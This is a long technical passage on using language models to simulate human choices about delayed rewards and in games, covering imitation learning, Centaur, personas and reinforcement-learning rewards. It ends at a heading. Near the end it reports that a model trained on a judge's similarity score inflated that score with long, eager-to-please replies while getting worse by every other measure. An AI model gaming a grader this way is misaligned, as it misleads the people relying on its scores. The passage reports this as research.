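Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, asked 206 people about that last point. When not knowing the payoff was the main reason for low confidence, participants said in about three quarters of cases that it made them unsure which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether low confidence indicates a mistake, but they stand by the conclusion about discounting because four kinds of evidence agree: confidence,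 consistency, shrinking payments and harder sums.

That defence is fairly persuasive. Some participants may have read "shrunk 12 times" as a kind of waiting, although the instructions stressed that payment was immediate. But that couldn't explain why ordinary delay questions produced a steeper curve when the numbers were harder to read. In other experiments, Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their choices were more likely to follow expert advice, which the difficulty of the choices also explains better than a firm preference does.

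### A language model trained only on sums

Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar explanation with Arithmetic-GPT, a small language model with about 10 million parameters. They trained it on no ordinary text, only on a million sums such as 0.8*1+0.8^2*10=+7.2, the kind of calculation an exponential discounter would make. In the main version, each amount and probability appeared about as often as it does in real life, with the amounts following the pattern of payments from British bank accounts.

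The researchers then stopped training and wrote human choice problems as sums, using a discount factor of 0.85 per year. They recorded 320 activations from the model's last layer for each of the two options and another 320 for the difference between them. They used these 960 numbers in a regression to predict how many people had chosen each option. The human choices came from two datasets, one from Gershman and Bhui's experiment with 221 people and the other with 12,906 participants.

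| Source of the prediction | Variance explained, 221 people | Variance explained, 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers, scrambled answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| LLaMA-3 representations, problems as text | 66.5% | 98.0% |
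| LLaMA-3 representations, problems as sums | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| LLaMA-3's own choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 60.6% | 94.0% |
| Fitted hyperbolic model | 53.4% | 36.1% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors in calculation could be the main reason people depart from rational choice. The results are impressive as predictions but weak evidence for that idea.

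The regression was fitted to human choices using Arithmetic-GPT's activations, and Arithmetic-GPT made no choices itself. The difference between a model's choices and its activations is large for LLaMA-3, a general language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Its own choices explained almost none of the variance in human choices, while a regression on its activations did about as well as one on Arithmetic-GPT's. A model can therefore contain information that helps predict human choices without choosing as people do.

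The regression also had 960 coefficients to adjust, while a hyperbolic model has few besides k. Zhu and colleagues checked for overfitting by testing the regressions on choices they had held back. On those choices, Arithmetic-GPT explained 57.1% and 83.7% of the variance in the two datasets. On the larger dataset, even the untrained network explained 50.4%, well above the 36.1% that the hyperbola explained on the data used to fit it. Much of the advantage over the hyperbola may therefore come from the regression's flexibility.

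The researchers scrambled the sums by giving the answers random signs, so the model could not learn to calculate correctly. On held-back choices in the smaller dataset, this version explained 55.3% and the version trained on correct answers explained 57.1%, a difference too small to distinguish given the standard errors. In the larger dataset, the scrambled version explained 68.3% instead of 83.7%, so learning the right answers helped there.

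However, a model does not seem to need skill at arithmetic for its activations to predict human choices. LLaMA-3's activations predicted them well, though it got the whole-number part of the answer right on only 39% of realistic sums. Arithmetic-GPT gave the correct answer to such sums a probability of 98% on average. Answers this accurate do not reproduce human errors, though the model's activations could still distort the numbers as people do.

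Zhu and colleagues also treat a discount factor of 0.85 per year as equivalent to 0.98 per month and 0.99 per day, but the correct values are about 0.987 per month and 0.9996 per day. The monthly figure is close enough, but 0.99 per day leaves only 2.6% of a reward's value after a year instead of 85%. It also gives a reward in 30 days a weight of 0.74, while a reward in one month gets 0.98. Any dataset that states short delays in days and long ones in months would therefore look steeply discounted at first and gently discounted later, even before a model is involved. All versions of Arithmetic-GPT received the same inputs, so comparisons between them are safer than claims about human patience.

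The researchers also reduced the activations for 0.99^0 through 0.99^30 to one dimension and found a curve like a hyperbola with k = 0.08, which is within the human range. But they had rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, while the true weights only fall from 1 to 0.74. Because k depends on that rescaling, its match with the human range means little. The version trained on evenly spread numbers had a less human-like curve but predicted intertemporal choices nearly as well.

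A better test would be to change the activations and see whether the model's choice changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues designed their choice questions for this purpose, with one-word answers so that they could copy activations from one question into another. To run this test on Arithmetic-GPT, researchers would first have to get it to make choices.

### Where the behaviour belongs in an agent

Each explanation calls for a different kind of simulated agent, and the agents would respond differently to changes in their situation.

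| Explanation | Where to put it | What should change the choice | Does the agent drop its plan as the date nears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | Reward: the weights in the objective | A binding commitment | Yes, if it is naive |
| Doubt that the payment will come | Beliefs | A guarantee | No |
| Doubt about when it will come | Beliefs | A fixed date | Yes, after learning that it won't come early |
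| Blurred view of the future | Computation: noise in estimating values | Imagining the reward in more detail | Yes, without foreseeing it |
| Difficult calculation | Computation: errors in combining amounts and delays | Doing the sum for the agent | Not from this error alone |
| Averaging over people | The mix of agents, each with its own γ | A different mix of people | No |

Judging by the experiments of Enke and colleagues, errors of computation best explain most of the discount curve's shape in questionnaires about money. A smaller part, the change in choices when both dates move, could still be a preference. For unpleasant work, a preference looks more likely. A designer who built the whole money curve into the reward would create agents that break their plans too often and don't improve when someone shows them the correct calculation.

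Human calculation errors are hard to simulate with a language model because the model makes different ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 erred by choosing whichever option came first, and a stronger model can easily calculate 50 × 0.96^12. To reproduce people's mistakes, a designer has to either add them deliberately, for example with a rule that pulls every valuation towards a default, or train the model on records of people making them.

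## Training a model to imitate recorded choices, and how imitation fails

Imitation learning trains a model to repeat recorded choices. It can easily reproduce the behaviour of people who join a gym and then stay at home, which training an agent on hyperbolically discounted rewards did not produce. If the records show someone joining in January and staying at home in February, the model will give both actions a high probability, even though no single plan contains both. The results depend heavily on where the examples come from.

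### Learning from a record of choices

Each record pairs a situation s with the action a that someone took. Imitation learning looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the average of

log π(a | s)

over all the records. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and supervised fine-tuning does it for a language model, with the text of the question as the situation.

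Suppose 100 people choose between $50 today and $100 in 100 days, and 70 of them take the $50. If a model assigns probability p to taking the $50, the log-likelihood of the recorded choices is 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. Training the model to maximize this quantity therefore teaches it how often people choose each option, not just which option is more popular.

The formula contains no reward function or discount factor, so a designer doesn't have to decide whether impatience is a preference or an error of calculation. But it doesn't specify what the model should do in situations missing from the records, where the model's answers depend on how it generalises from the examples and from its earlier training.

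Researchers usually report the average of −log π(a | s), the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A model that gives each of two options probability 0.5 scores 0.69. In the example, the best possible score is 0.61, because nothing in the question shows who will wait. A model that also sees a person's earlier answers can do better. If half of a population has k = 0.002 and the other half has k = 0.1, the answer to one well-chosen question is enough to tell which half a person is in.

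### Examples written by another language model

The cheapest source of examples is another language model. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play various people, collected 10 answers per condition, and trained a small neural network to reproduce how often GPT-4 gave each answer. They used no human choices in training because they assumed that language models already contain a model of human behaviour.

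One experiment imitated the marshmallow test. GPT-4 played a child who could have one candy now or two after a wait.

| Age of the child | Waited two hours | Waited 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Coletta and colleagues lengthened the original test's 15-minute wait to two hours for their main experiment, after noticing that GPT-4 tended to wait out the 15 minutes. Their network then took the candy when simulating a two-year-old and waited when simulating a five-year-old. They suggest that children may have changed in fifty years, but also wonder whether the model is too rational. Either way, researchers can adjust the delay like this only if they already know how children behave, which is what the simulation is supposed to predict.

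The comparison with real children is also loose. Coletta and colleagues report that the original study tested 32 children aged 3 to 8, so it provides no data on two-year-olds. Most of those children failed to wait when they could see the treats, while about 75% waited when they couldn't. GPT-4's instructions didn't specify whether the candy was in sight. Ten answers are also very few, since a child who waits a quarter of the time would still not wait in any of ten trials about 6% of the time.

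GPT-4 judged lengths of time only roughly. When playing a five-year-old, it refused to wait two years for a second candy but agreed to wait two months. When playing a child who dislikes bitter tastes, it also waited two hours for a second bitter melon so it could try to trade the melons for something sweet.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to collect candy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.3, it took one candy immediately, because two candies one step later were worth only 0.6 of a candy. The researchers' objection that nobody knows which γ corresponds to a two-year-old is fair, but asking GPT-4 helps only if its answers match how two-year-olds behave.

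A strange policy can also produce a plausible result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. When GPT-4 played a responder who cared about fairness, it accepted an equal split only 4 times in 10. It rejected every offer of 6 to 9 dollars but always accepted all 10. The trained players still settled on roughly equal splits, because the only other offer the responder accepted left the proposer with nothing.

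Playing an ordinary "human" responder, GPT-4 accepted offers of 2 dollars in 2 of 10 cases and 3 dollars in 9 of 10. At those rates, a proposer earns an average of 1.60 dollars by offering 2 and 6.30 by offering 3. The trained proposer still settled on offering 2, so either the network accepted low offers more often than they were accepted in its examples or the proposer learned poorly.

### A report due in four days

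Coletta and colleagues' other experiment on time was about procrastination. A student must write a report within four days and will miss the film shown on the day they write it. The films get better each day, so the student gives up 1 by writing on the first day, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and 7 on the fourth. The student receives credit worth 14 on the last day, no matter when they write the report.

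The researchers say it is unclear how to modify standard reinforcement learning so that it produces procrastination, but for this problem a few multiplications are enough. Each day until the deadline, a quasi-hyperbolic student with β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the values in the paper's appendix, compares today's cost with 0.4 times the cost on a later day. The credit drops out of the comparison because it is the same in every case.

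| Day | Cost of writing today | Naive student's weighted cost of waiting | Sophisticated student's weighted cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so waits | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so waits |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so waits | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so writes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so waits | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so would wait |
| 4 | 7 | must write | would have to write |

The naive student keeps expecting to write the next day and ends up writing on day 4, at a cost of 7. The sophisticated student writes on day 2, seeing that waiting would mean writing on day 4. A student with no present bias writes on day 1. The appendix derives day 2 for the sophisticated student, and Lesmana and Pun had already published a general algorithm for sophisticated agents in 2021.

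Even an unmodified algorithm can produce a late report. On day 1, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 per day values the four costs at 1, 1, 1 and 0.875, so it plans to write on day 4. It follows that plan and never postpones the report.

We can't tell these cases apart from GPT-4's answers, because the researchers asked it only once to name the day the student writes. "Day 3" could describe a student who chose that day in advance or one who put the work off twice. Asking the model each morning, with the earlier days in its prompt, would show which it was.

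GPT-4 chose the first day more often when playing students with higher grades. Coletta and colleagues cite a study of 379 students in which procrastination was associated with lower grades. But they told GPT-4 in the prompt that grades measure commitment to academic work, which strongly hints at the expected answer. When they extended the deadline to ten days, GPT-4 mostly chose days in the middle of the period, and the first-day pattern disappeared.

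The example also depends on an extreme present bias. With these costs, a student delays on day 1 only if β is below 0.5, whereas the pooled estimates for effort were mostly around 0.9. A β of 0.9 can still cause a long delay if the cost rises only slightly each day. With costs of 10, 10.5, 11 and 11.5, a naive student with β = 0.9 again waits until the last day.

### Ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on it to create a model called Centaur.

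Each training text contains the instructions and one participant's whole session, including what the person saw, chose and got as feedback. The training counted only the model's predictions of the choices, so the model was not trained to write the instructions. The researchers kept the original model frozen and trained small added components, called adapters, which amount to 0.15% of the model's size.

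The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of the training. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was available.

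Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions in every experiment, including those on intertemporal choice. This is good evidence that Centaur fits individual participants, since its input includes what a person chose earlier in the session. It doesn't show that Centaur reverses its preferences as people do, because a model can predict an impatient participant's next answer well just from the fact that they have taken today's money on every question so far.

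Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. It predicted people's choices better than Llama did when a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and when people chose among three slot machines. Its weakest result was on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, where lower is better. Random guessing would score 1.61 if participants had five answers to choose from, as in the law school test that inspired the questions.

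### What do Centaur's predictions depend on?

Some critics suspected that Centaur mostly continues patterns in people's earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two 2025 studies, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, each covering four experiments. Both found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the history of choices. If the same holds for choices about delayed money, changing the sums or dates might hardly affect Centaur's answers, which would make it useless for testing a new pension scheme.

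Oh and Gobet tested this explanation on about thirty experiments, using smaller models trained on the same data. When they replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Shuffling the questions made a difference only where they depended on earlier answers. Some of the loss may come from the placeholders, which the models had never seen in training, but a model that relied only on earlier choices would not have lost so much.

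A separate objection is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it could as easily learn patterns that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as people repeating actions that never bring a reward. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what people can and can't do. They also point out that the human participants never saw the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads. This matters more for tasks with pictures or time pressure than for a questionnaire about money, which is already text.

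In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues gave language models a description of the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning and planning, without training them on it. The models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. At least on that task, a good fit requires neither training on human choices nor human-like thinking.

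In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur's 160 experiments are really a single task, in which the model reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. This description seems right, and it seems to weaken the claim that Centaur is a step towards a general theory of the mind. It matters less to someone who only wants a simulated agent, because that agent's task is to predict what a participant does next. The lack of a mechanism becomes a problem when circumstances change, for example when a government guarantees pensions, because Centaur's training objective does not separate distrust of the pension fund from impatience.

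A useful imitator of familiar experiments doesn't have to be large. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Fine-tuning improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, close to the 0.524 of their reproduction of Centaur. With larger adapters, it matched Centaur. Making the model more than twenty times bigger improved the score by only another 0.019. (These scores average over tasks, so they aren't comparable with the 0.44 that Binz and colleagues reported.)

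### Examples computed from a utility function

A designer who already has a theory of how people choose can calculate the training examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. They wrote a utility function, a formula for how much an agent values each outcome, and worked out the best strategy for 400 sets of payoffs. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the reasoning and answers.

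The researchers made two agents this way. One weighed only its own payoff, while the other gave half the weight to its own payoff and half to a moral consideration, how well it would do if everyone acted as it did. They then had each agent play three kinds of game and estimated which utility function best described its choices.

| | Dislike of getting less than others | Dislike of getting more than others | Moral weight |
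|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agent, after training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral agent, after training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The moral agent came fairly close to its target moral weight, but it kept most of GPT-4o's dislike of getting more than others. The selfish agent moved away from its target moral weight of zero. Lu and colleagues suggest either that the moral weight is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, or that 400 examples were too few.

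The selfish agent also made a clear error in the game it had trained on. It always cooperated when it moved first, even in a version where, given the agent's stated expectations of the other player, cooperating would earn about 27 points on average and defecting about 50. The researchers had favoured examples in which the selfish strategy differed from several alternatives, and in many of these, cooperating first was the best move, so the agent may have learned to cooperate first without learning when doing so earns more points.

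None of these utility functions involves time, but the same method could teach a model a discount function. A program could generate thousands of pairs of dated payments, calculate x/(1 + kt) for each payment, and record the payment with the larger value as the answer. A designer could put k in the agent's instructions, as Lu and colleagues did with the moral weight for their moral agent, so that one model could simulate many people. Drawing k from its distribution in a human population would make the variation among agents realistic. Adding some randomness to the answers would keep each agent from being perfectly consistent.

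To teach the model preference reversals, the examples would need to show the same person first planning to wait for the larger sum and later taking the smaller one. The selection problem could easily return if most examples are ones where hyperbolic and exponential discounters disagree, because the model might then learn to take any money available today. Testing the model on new sums and delays would show whether it had learned the discount rate k.

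An agent trained to apply a discounting formula could reproduce only the patterns in that formula. If Enke and colleagues are right that people's answers reflect errors of calculation, an agent trained to calculate a hyperbola correctly would imitate those answers without making the errors that produce them.

### Small errors that grow over a sequence

A model trained by imitation can look accurate when tested on one choice at a time and still go wrong in a long simulation. It learns from situations that people reached, but in a simulation its own choices determine what it faces next. A mistake can lead it into a situation that the records hardly cover, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

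Suppose savers who left their pension alone last month have a 5% chance of withdrawing money this month, while those who withdrew last month have a 50% chance of doing so again. In the long run, they withdraw in 9.1% of months. A model learns the 5% correctly, but its training data contain few withdrawals, and it estimates the chance of a repeat at 70%. When it predicts the next month from real savers' histories, it predicts withdrawals in 10.9% of months, which looks like a small error. When it acts on a history of its own choices, it withdraws in 14.3% of months.

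Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in three experiments. In one, where participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In the two-step task, its simulated participants differed in their learning strategies much as people do. Errors evidently didn't ruin these simulations, but none of the experiments involved delayed money, and a simulated saver would have to stay realistic over decades of monthly decisions.

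### Too little variation

Language models tend to vary less than people, both from one decision to the next and from one simulated person to another. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, measured this in an auction. Forty people had set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, in each of 60 rounds. The researchers gave each model forty personas based on real demographic profiles and the same instructions.

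| | Average price | Standard deviation | Entropy in bits | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 5.08 | – |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.8 | 2.92 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 8.2 | 2.96 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o after seeing 30 human rounds | 27.1 | 21.9 | 4.62 | 0.05 |

Entropy measures how many different prices a group uses and how evenly it uses them. People's 5.08 bits are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 34 prices, and GPT-4o's 1.43 bits to choosing evenly among fewer than three. The last column gives the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of prices; 0 means the distributions are identical.

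Feng and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is one cause of the models' limited variation, because it shifts probability towards answers raters prefer. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words had little effect. Telling the models to seek risk increased the variation somewhat but raised GPT-4o's average price to 82, far above people's 27.

Examples of human choices worked much better. The researchers put the first 30 rounds of a person's prices in GPT-4o's prompt and asked it to continue. This restored nearly all the missing variation without further training.

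However, shuffling the 30 rounds barely changed the result. The measures in the table also ignore order, so they show that GPT-4o learned which prices people set, but not whether it learned how people move from one price to another. In one of the paper's examples, the model missed a person's sudden change of strategy. This is a serious limitation for simulating preference reversals, which depend on the order of a person's choices.

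The match to individuals was also looser than the match to the group. An earlier version of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* compared each agent with the person whose rounds it had seen. The average distance between them was 0.31, down from 0.62 without the examples. Some of this distance is chance, since two sets of 30 prices from the same person could easily differ by 0.2.

### Too rational, or wrong in other ways

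Several studies have found that language models predict more rational choices than people make, as Pilli and Nallur (2026) note in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. Ryan Liu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with choices between gambles. A likely cause is that companies train models to give correct and sensible answers, which are often poor predictions of what people will do.

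A network trained to imitate a language model's simulated choices also learns the ways those choices differ from people's. When GPT-4 simulated three-year-olds, they mostly waited the full 15 minutes, and a network trained on those answers would have learned to be just as patient. Records of human choices include people's mistakes, which is one of the strongest reasons to use them.

Models sometimes do reproduce human biases. Pilli and Nallur studied status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has, in conversations between a chatbot and 1,100 people. Agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced the bias when given the participants' demographic details and the earlier conversation.

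GPT-4o can also err in the opposite direction. In Lu and colleagues' baseline tests, it cooperated as first mover in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 30% for people, and hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, so a correction that made them cooperate more often, as people do, would make GPT-4o less like people.

### New tasks

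What a model learns from one set of experiments may not carry over to another. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 new experiments from a later collection, Psych-201. On familiar tasks, all fourteen fine-tuned models had beaten the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did on the new tasks. Larger models had a clear advantage on the new tasks, although size had barely mattered on the familiar ones.

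More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since each doubling had brought a smaller gain than the last, but a wider range of experiments might. A designer who wants realistic choices about pensions should therefore add decisions with long delays and large sums to the training data, rather than thousands more answers about 50 dollars.

A preference learned in one task can transfer badly to another. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to be selfish using only the prisoner's dilemma, then had it play an ultimatum game. In one version, accepting an unequal offer earned 15 points and rejecting it earned 10, so a selfish agent should always accept. People accepted 81% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time before training, but never accepted after training on 400 examples of selfish reasoning. An agent that had learned k from choices about money could fail in a similar way when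 deciding whether to put off a report.

### Personas that flatten differences

Giving the model a short description of each person would restore only some of the differences between people. The description leaves out most of what makes people differ, and a model that gives the typical answer for each description removes the variation among people who share it. For example, if every simulated person were as patient as the average for their country, the standard deviation of patience would be less than half that of real people, given the 20% limit that Ruggeri and colleagues found.

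Coletta and colleagues' simulated children show an extreme form of this. GPT-4 waited every time when simulating a four-year-old or a five-year-old, although real children of the same age differ. In Feng and colleagues' auction, GPT-4o concentrated on a few prices even when given forty demographic profiles.

More detailed personas sometimes help. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built 1,000 personas from a survey that measured 21 traits in real people, including patience, generosity and aversion to risk. The models then played an ultimatum game with 100 coins. Without personas, they accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. With all 21 traits, the distance between the distributions of GPT-4o's acceptances and people's fell by about 69%.

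The personas helped less with the models' offers, reducing the distance between GPT-4o's offers and people's by only 18%. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always offered 40 coins without a persona, and its offers still varied little across a thousand personas, clustering tightly around 50. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that proposing is harder to simulate because it requires predicting how the other player will react.

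The traits and the human game results came from different groups of people, so this experiment could test only whether the agents as a group behaved like the people as a group. To find out whether giving an agent one person's measured level of patience makes it choose like that person, researchers would need the choices that person made afterward between sooner and later rewards.

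## Rewarding a model for resembling people

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that people gave. Reinforcement learning can score whatever the model produces, so a designer can also train the reasoning that comes before an answer, or score a whole simulated conversation. The reward here measures how closely the model resembles a person, not payoffs inside the simulation.

### Guessing a choice or stating its probability

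Suppose 60% of people take 50 dollars today and 40% wait for 100 dollars in 100 days. A model picks one option and gets a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn person picked the same one, and 0 otherwise. If it takes the 50 dollars with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is largest at q = 1, so training pushes the model to take the 50 dollars every time, and the simulation no longer includes people who wait.

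A logarithmic score, the kind that supervised fine-tuning maximises, avoids this. Here it averages 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q).

| Probability of taking the 50 dollars | Average reward for guessing | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.60 | minus infinity |

The logarithmic score is highest at 0.6, the true share. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

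The choice of score strongly affects the patience of a simulated population. Suppose a third of people have a discount rate of k = 0.002, a third have 0.013 and a third have 0.1. In every choice between two payments, the majority then chooses the same option as the middle third. A model rewarded for guessing correctly therefore learns to choose like someone with k = 0.013, and if it simulates a thousand people, they all choose that way.

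An economist would notice the difference by offering everyone a choice between 50 dollars today and a larger sum in 100 days, then gradually raising the larger sum. A third of real people choose to wait once the larger sum passes 60 dollars, another third once it passes 115, and the rest once it passes 550. The simulated people all choose to wait once it passes 115.

The damage is smaller if the model has seen a person's earlier answers, because the most common answer among similar people is then more often the right one. But the reward still removes any randomness left in that person's choices.

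*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions as people from different countries. A reward for matching one respondent's exact answer, with a penalty that grew with the size of the error, raised accuracy only from 38.4% to 38.6%. A second reward, based on how common each answer was among people from that country, raised accuracy to 47.5%, but the variation in the model's answers collapsed.

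Apart from the penalty, the two rewards have the same average, because the chance of matching a random respondent equals the share of people who gave that answer. The second reward uses this share directly, which avoids the noise of individual matches. This may be why only the second reward had an effect.

### How a minority can vanish during training

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

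A designer can reward the mix of answers in the whole group, so that a group with 60% early takers scores better than one with 100%. *MaD-RL* (2026) studies such rewards and finds that training with them can also nearly eliminate minority answers. In some runs, a kind of answer included in the target mix fell below 2% of the model's output. Once every answer in a group is of the same kind, all of them get the same score for the mix. No answer scores above the average, so the reward no longer pushes the model towards the missing kind.

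If such an answer appears 2% of the time, about 78% of groups of 12 would contain none. Supervised training beforehand gets the model to produce some answers of each kind, but *MaD-RL* reports that this does not prevent the problem.

### Predicting how many people take a gamble

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, had a model write down a percentage instead of choosing. (Zhu also worked on Arithmetic-GPT.) The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, read a choice between two gambles, reasoned in writing, and predicted what share of people would take option B. Its reward was

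R = 1 − |q − p|

where q is the predicted share and p the real one. Predictions that did not add up to 100% earned nothing from this formula, and the model could earn up to 0.5 more for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format.

This reward is highest when q equals p, but only because p is a share of many people. If a designer scored the prediction against one person's choice, so that p was either 1 or 0, the average reward in the earlier example would again be 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), and the model would learn to predict 100%.

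The researchers trained the model on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others. With reinforcement learning, its typical error was about 12 percentage points, and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning did equally well. A specialised neural network from earlier work had an error of about 11 points. Reinforcement learning therefore did not improve the predictions, and it used much more computing because the model had to write 12 reasoned answers to each problem.

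The training added reasoning, in which the model mostly calculated the average payoff of each gamble and considered people's dislike of risk. This reasoning responded to the pattern in the data. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a program that always took the higher average payoff, the reasoning shifted towards comparing averages, though it still sometimes included dislike of risk.

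The model's reasoning is weaker evidence of how people think, because the reward depended on the predicted number and many lines of reasoning could lead to the same number. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also expect this training to draw out theories the model already contains rather than discover new ones. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, failed to compare average payoffs in its reasoning, and its predictions were clearly worse after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

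Predicted shares are also not enough to simulate individual people. Drawing each answer independently from those shares would match the split on every question, but no simulated person would have steady habits.

### Scoring a written reply

People can reply to a conversation in countless ways, so researchers who simulate conversations have no percentages to compare. They have used three main reward signals instead. Here, x is the conversation so far, u is what the model knows about the person, z is the model's reasoning, y is its reply, and y\* is the person's real reply, which is n tokens long.

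| Signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Probability of the real reply | (1/n)·log p(y\* given x, u and z) |
| Similarity to the real reply | a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well y matches y\* |
| Which reply looks human | a judge's score from 1 to 7, where 7 means that y looks far more likely than y\* to be the person's |

The judge is usually another language model.

A similarity score can miss the detail that matters. For example, "I'd rather have the money in 30 days" and "I'd rather have the money in 300 days" are nearly the same sentence, but the delays are very different. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict how webpages, programs and users will respond to an agent, and describes this problem in simulated shops. A prediction could be close to the truth in both wording and meaning but leave out the product that the agent was looking for.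 One remedy the survey describes is to check whether the agent would take the same next step after reading the prediction as after reading the actual response.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared the first two signals. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 11,118 everyday conversations to predict what a speaker would say next. For the similarity reward, an untrained copy of the model scored each reply out of 2, based on whether it had the same meaning as the real reply and contained all its information. Two people then compared 100 replies with the real ones and picked the more natural in each pair, without knowing which was real.

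| Training | Judge's score at the end | Average log-probability of real replies | Picked over the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability reward, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Similarity reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |

The similarity reward made the model worse by every measure except the reward itself. The model began writing long, eager-to-please replies full of needless affirmations and side details. Reasoning before replying helped it raise the judge's score but made its replies even less like real ones. With the probability reward, reasoning seemed to help, but the gain over supervised training, as measured by people's choices, is far too small to trust with 100 replies.

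The probability reward has a drawback for anyone who wants simulated people with steady characters, because it favours hedged predictions over reasoning that settles on a definite person, unless the model has evidence about who the person is. The reward averages the logarithm of the probability given to the real person's choice over the model's lines of reasoning. Suppose the reasoning describes an impatient person in 60% of runs and a patient one in 40%, and the model then gives the matching choice a probability of 99%. Over many runs it takes the 50 dollars about 60% of the time, as people do, but its average score is −2.22 because the described person often differs from the real one. A model that always gives taking the 50 dollars a probability of 60% scores −0.67 on average.

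### Turing-RL

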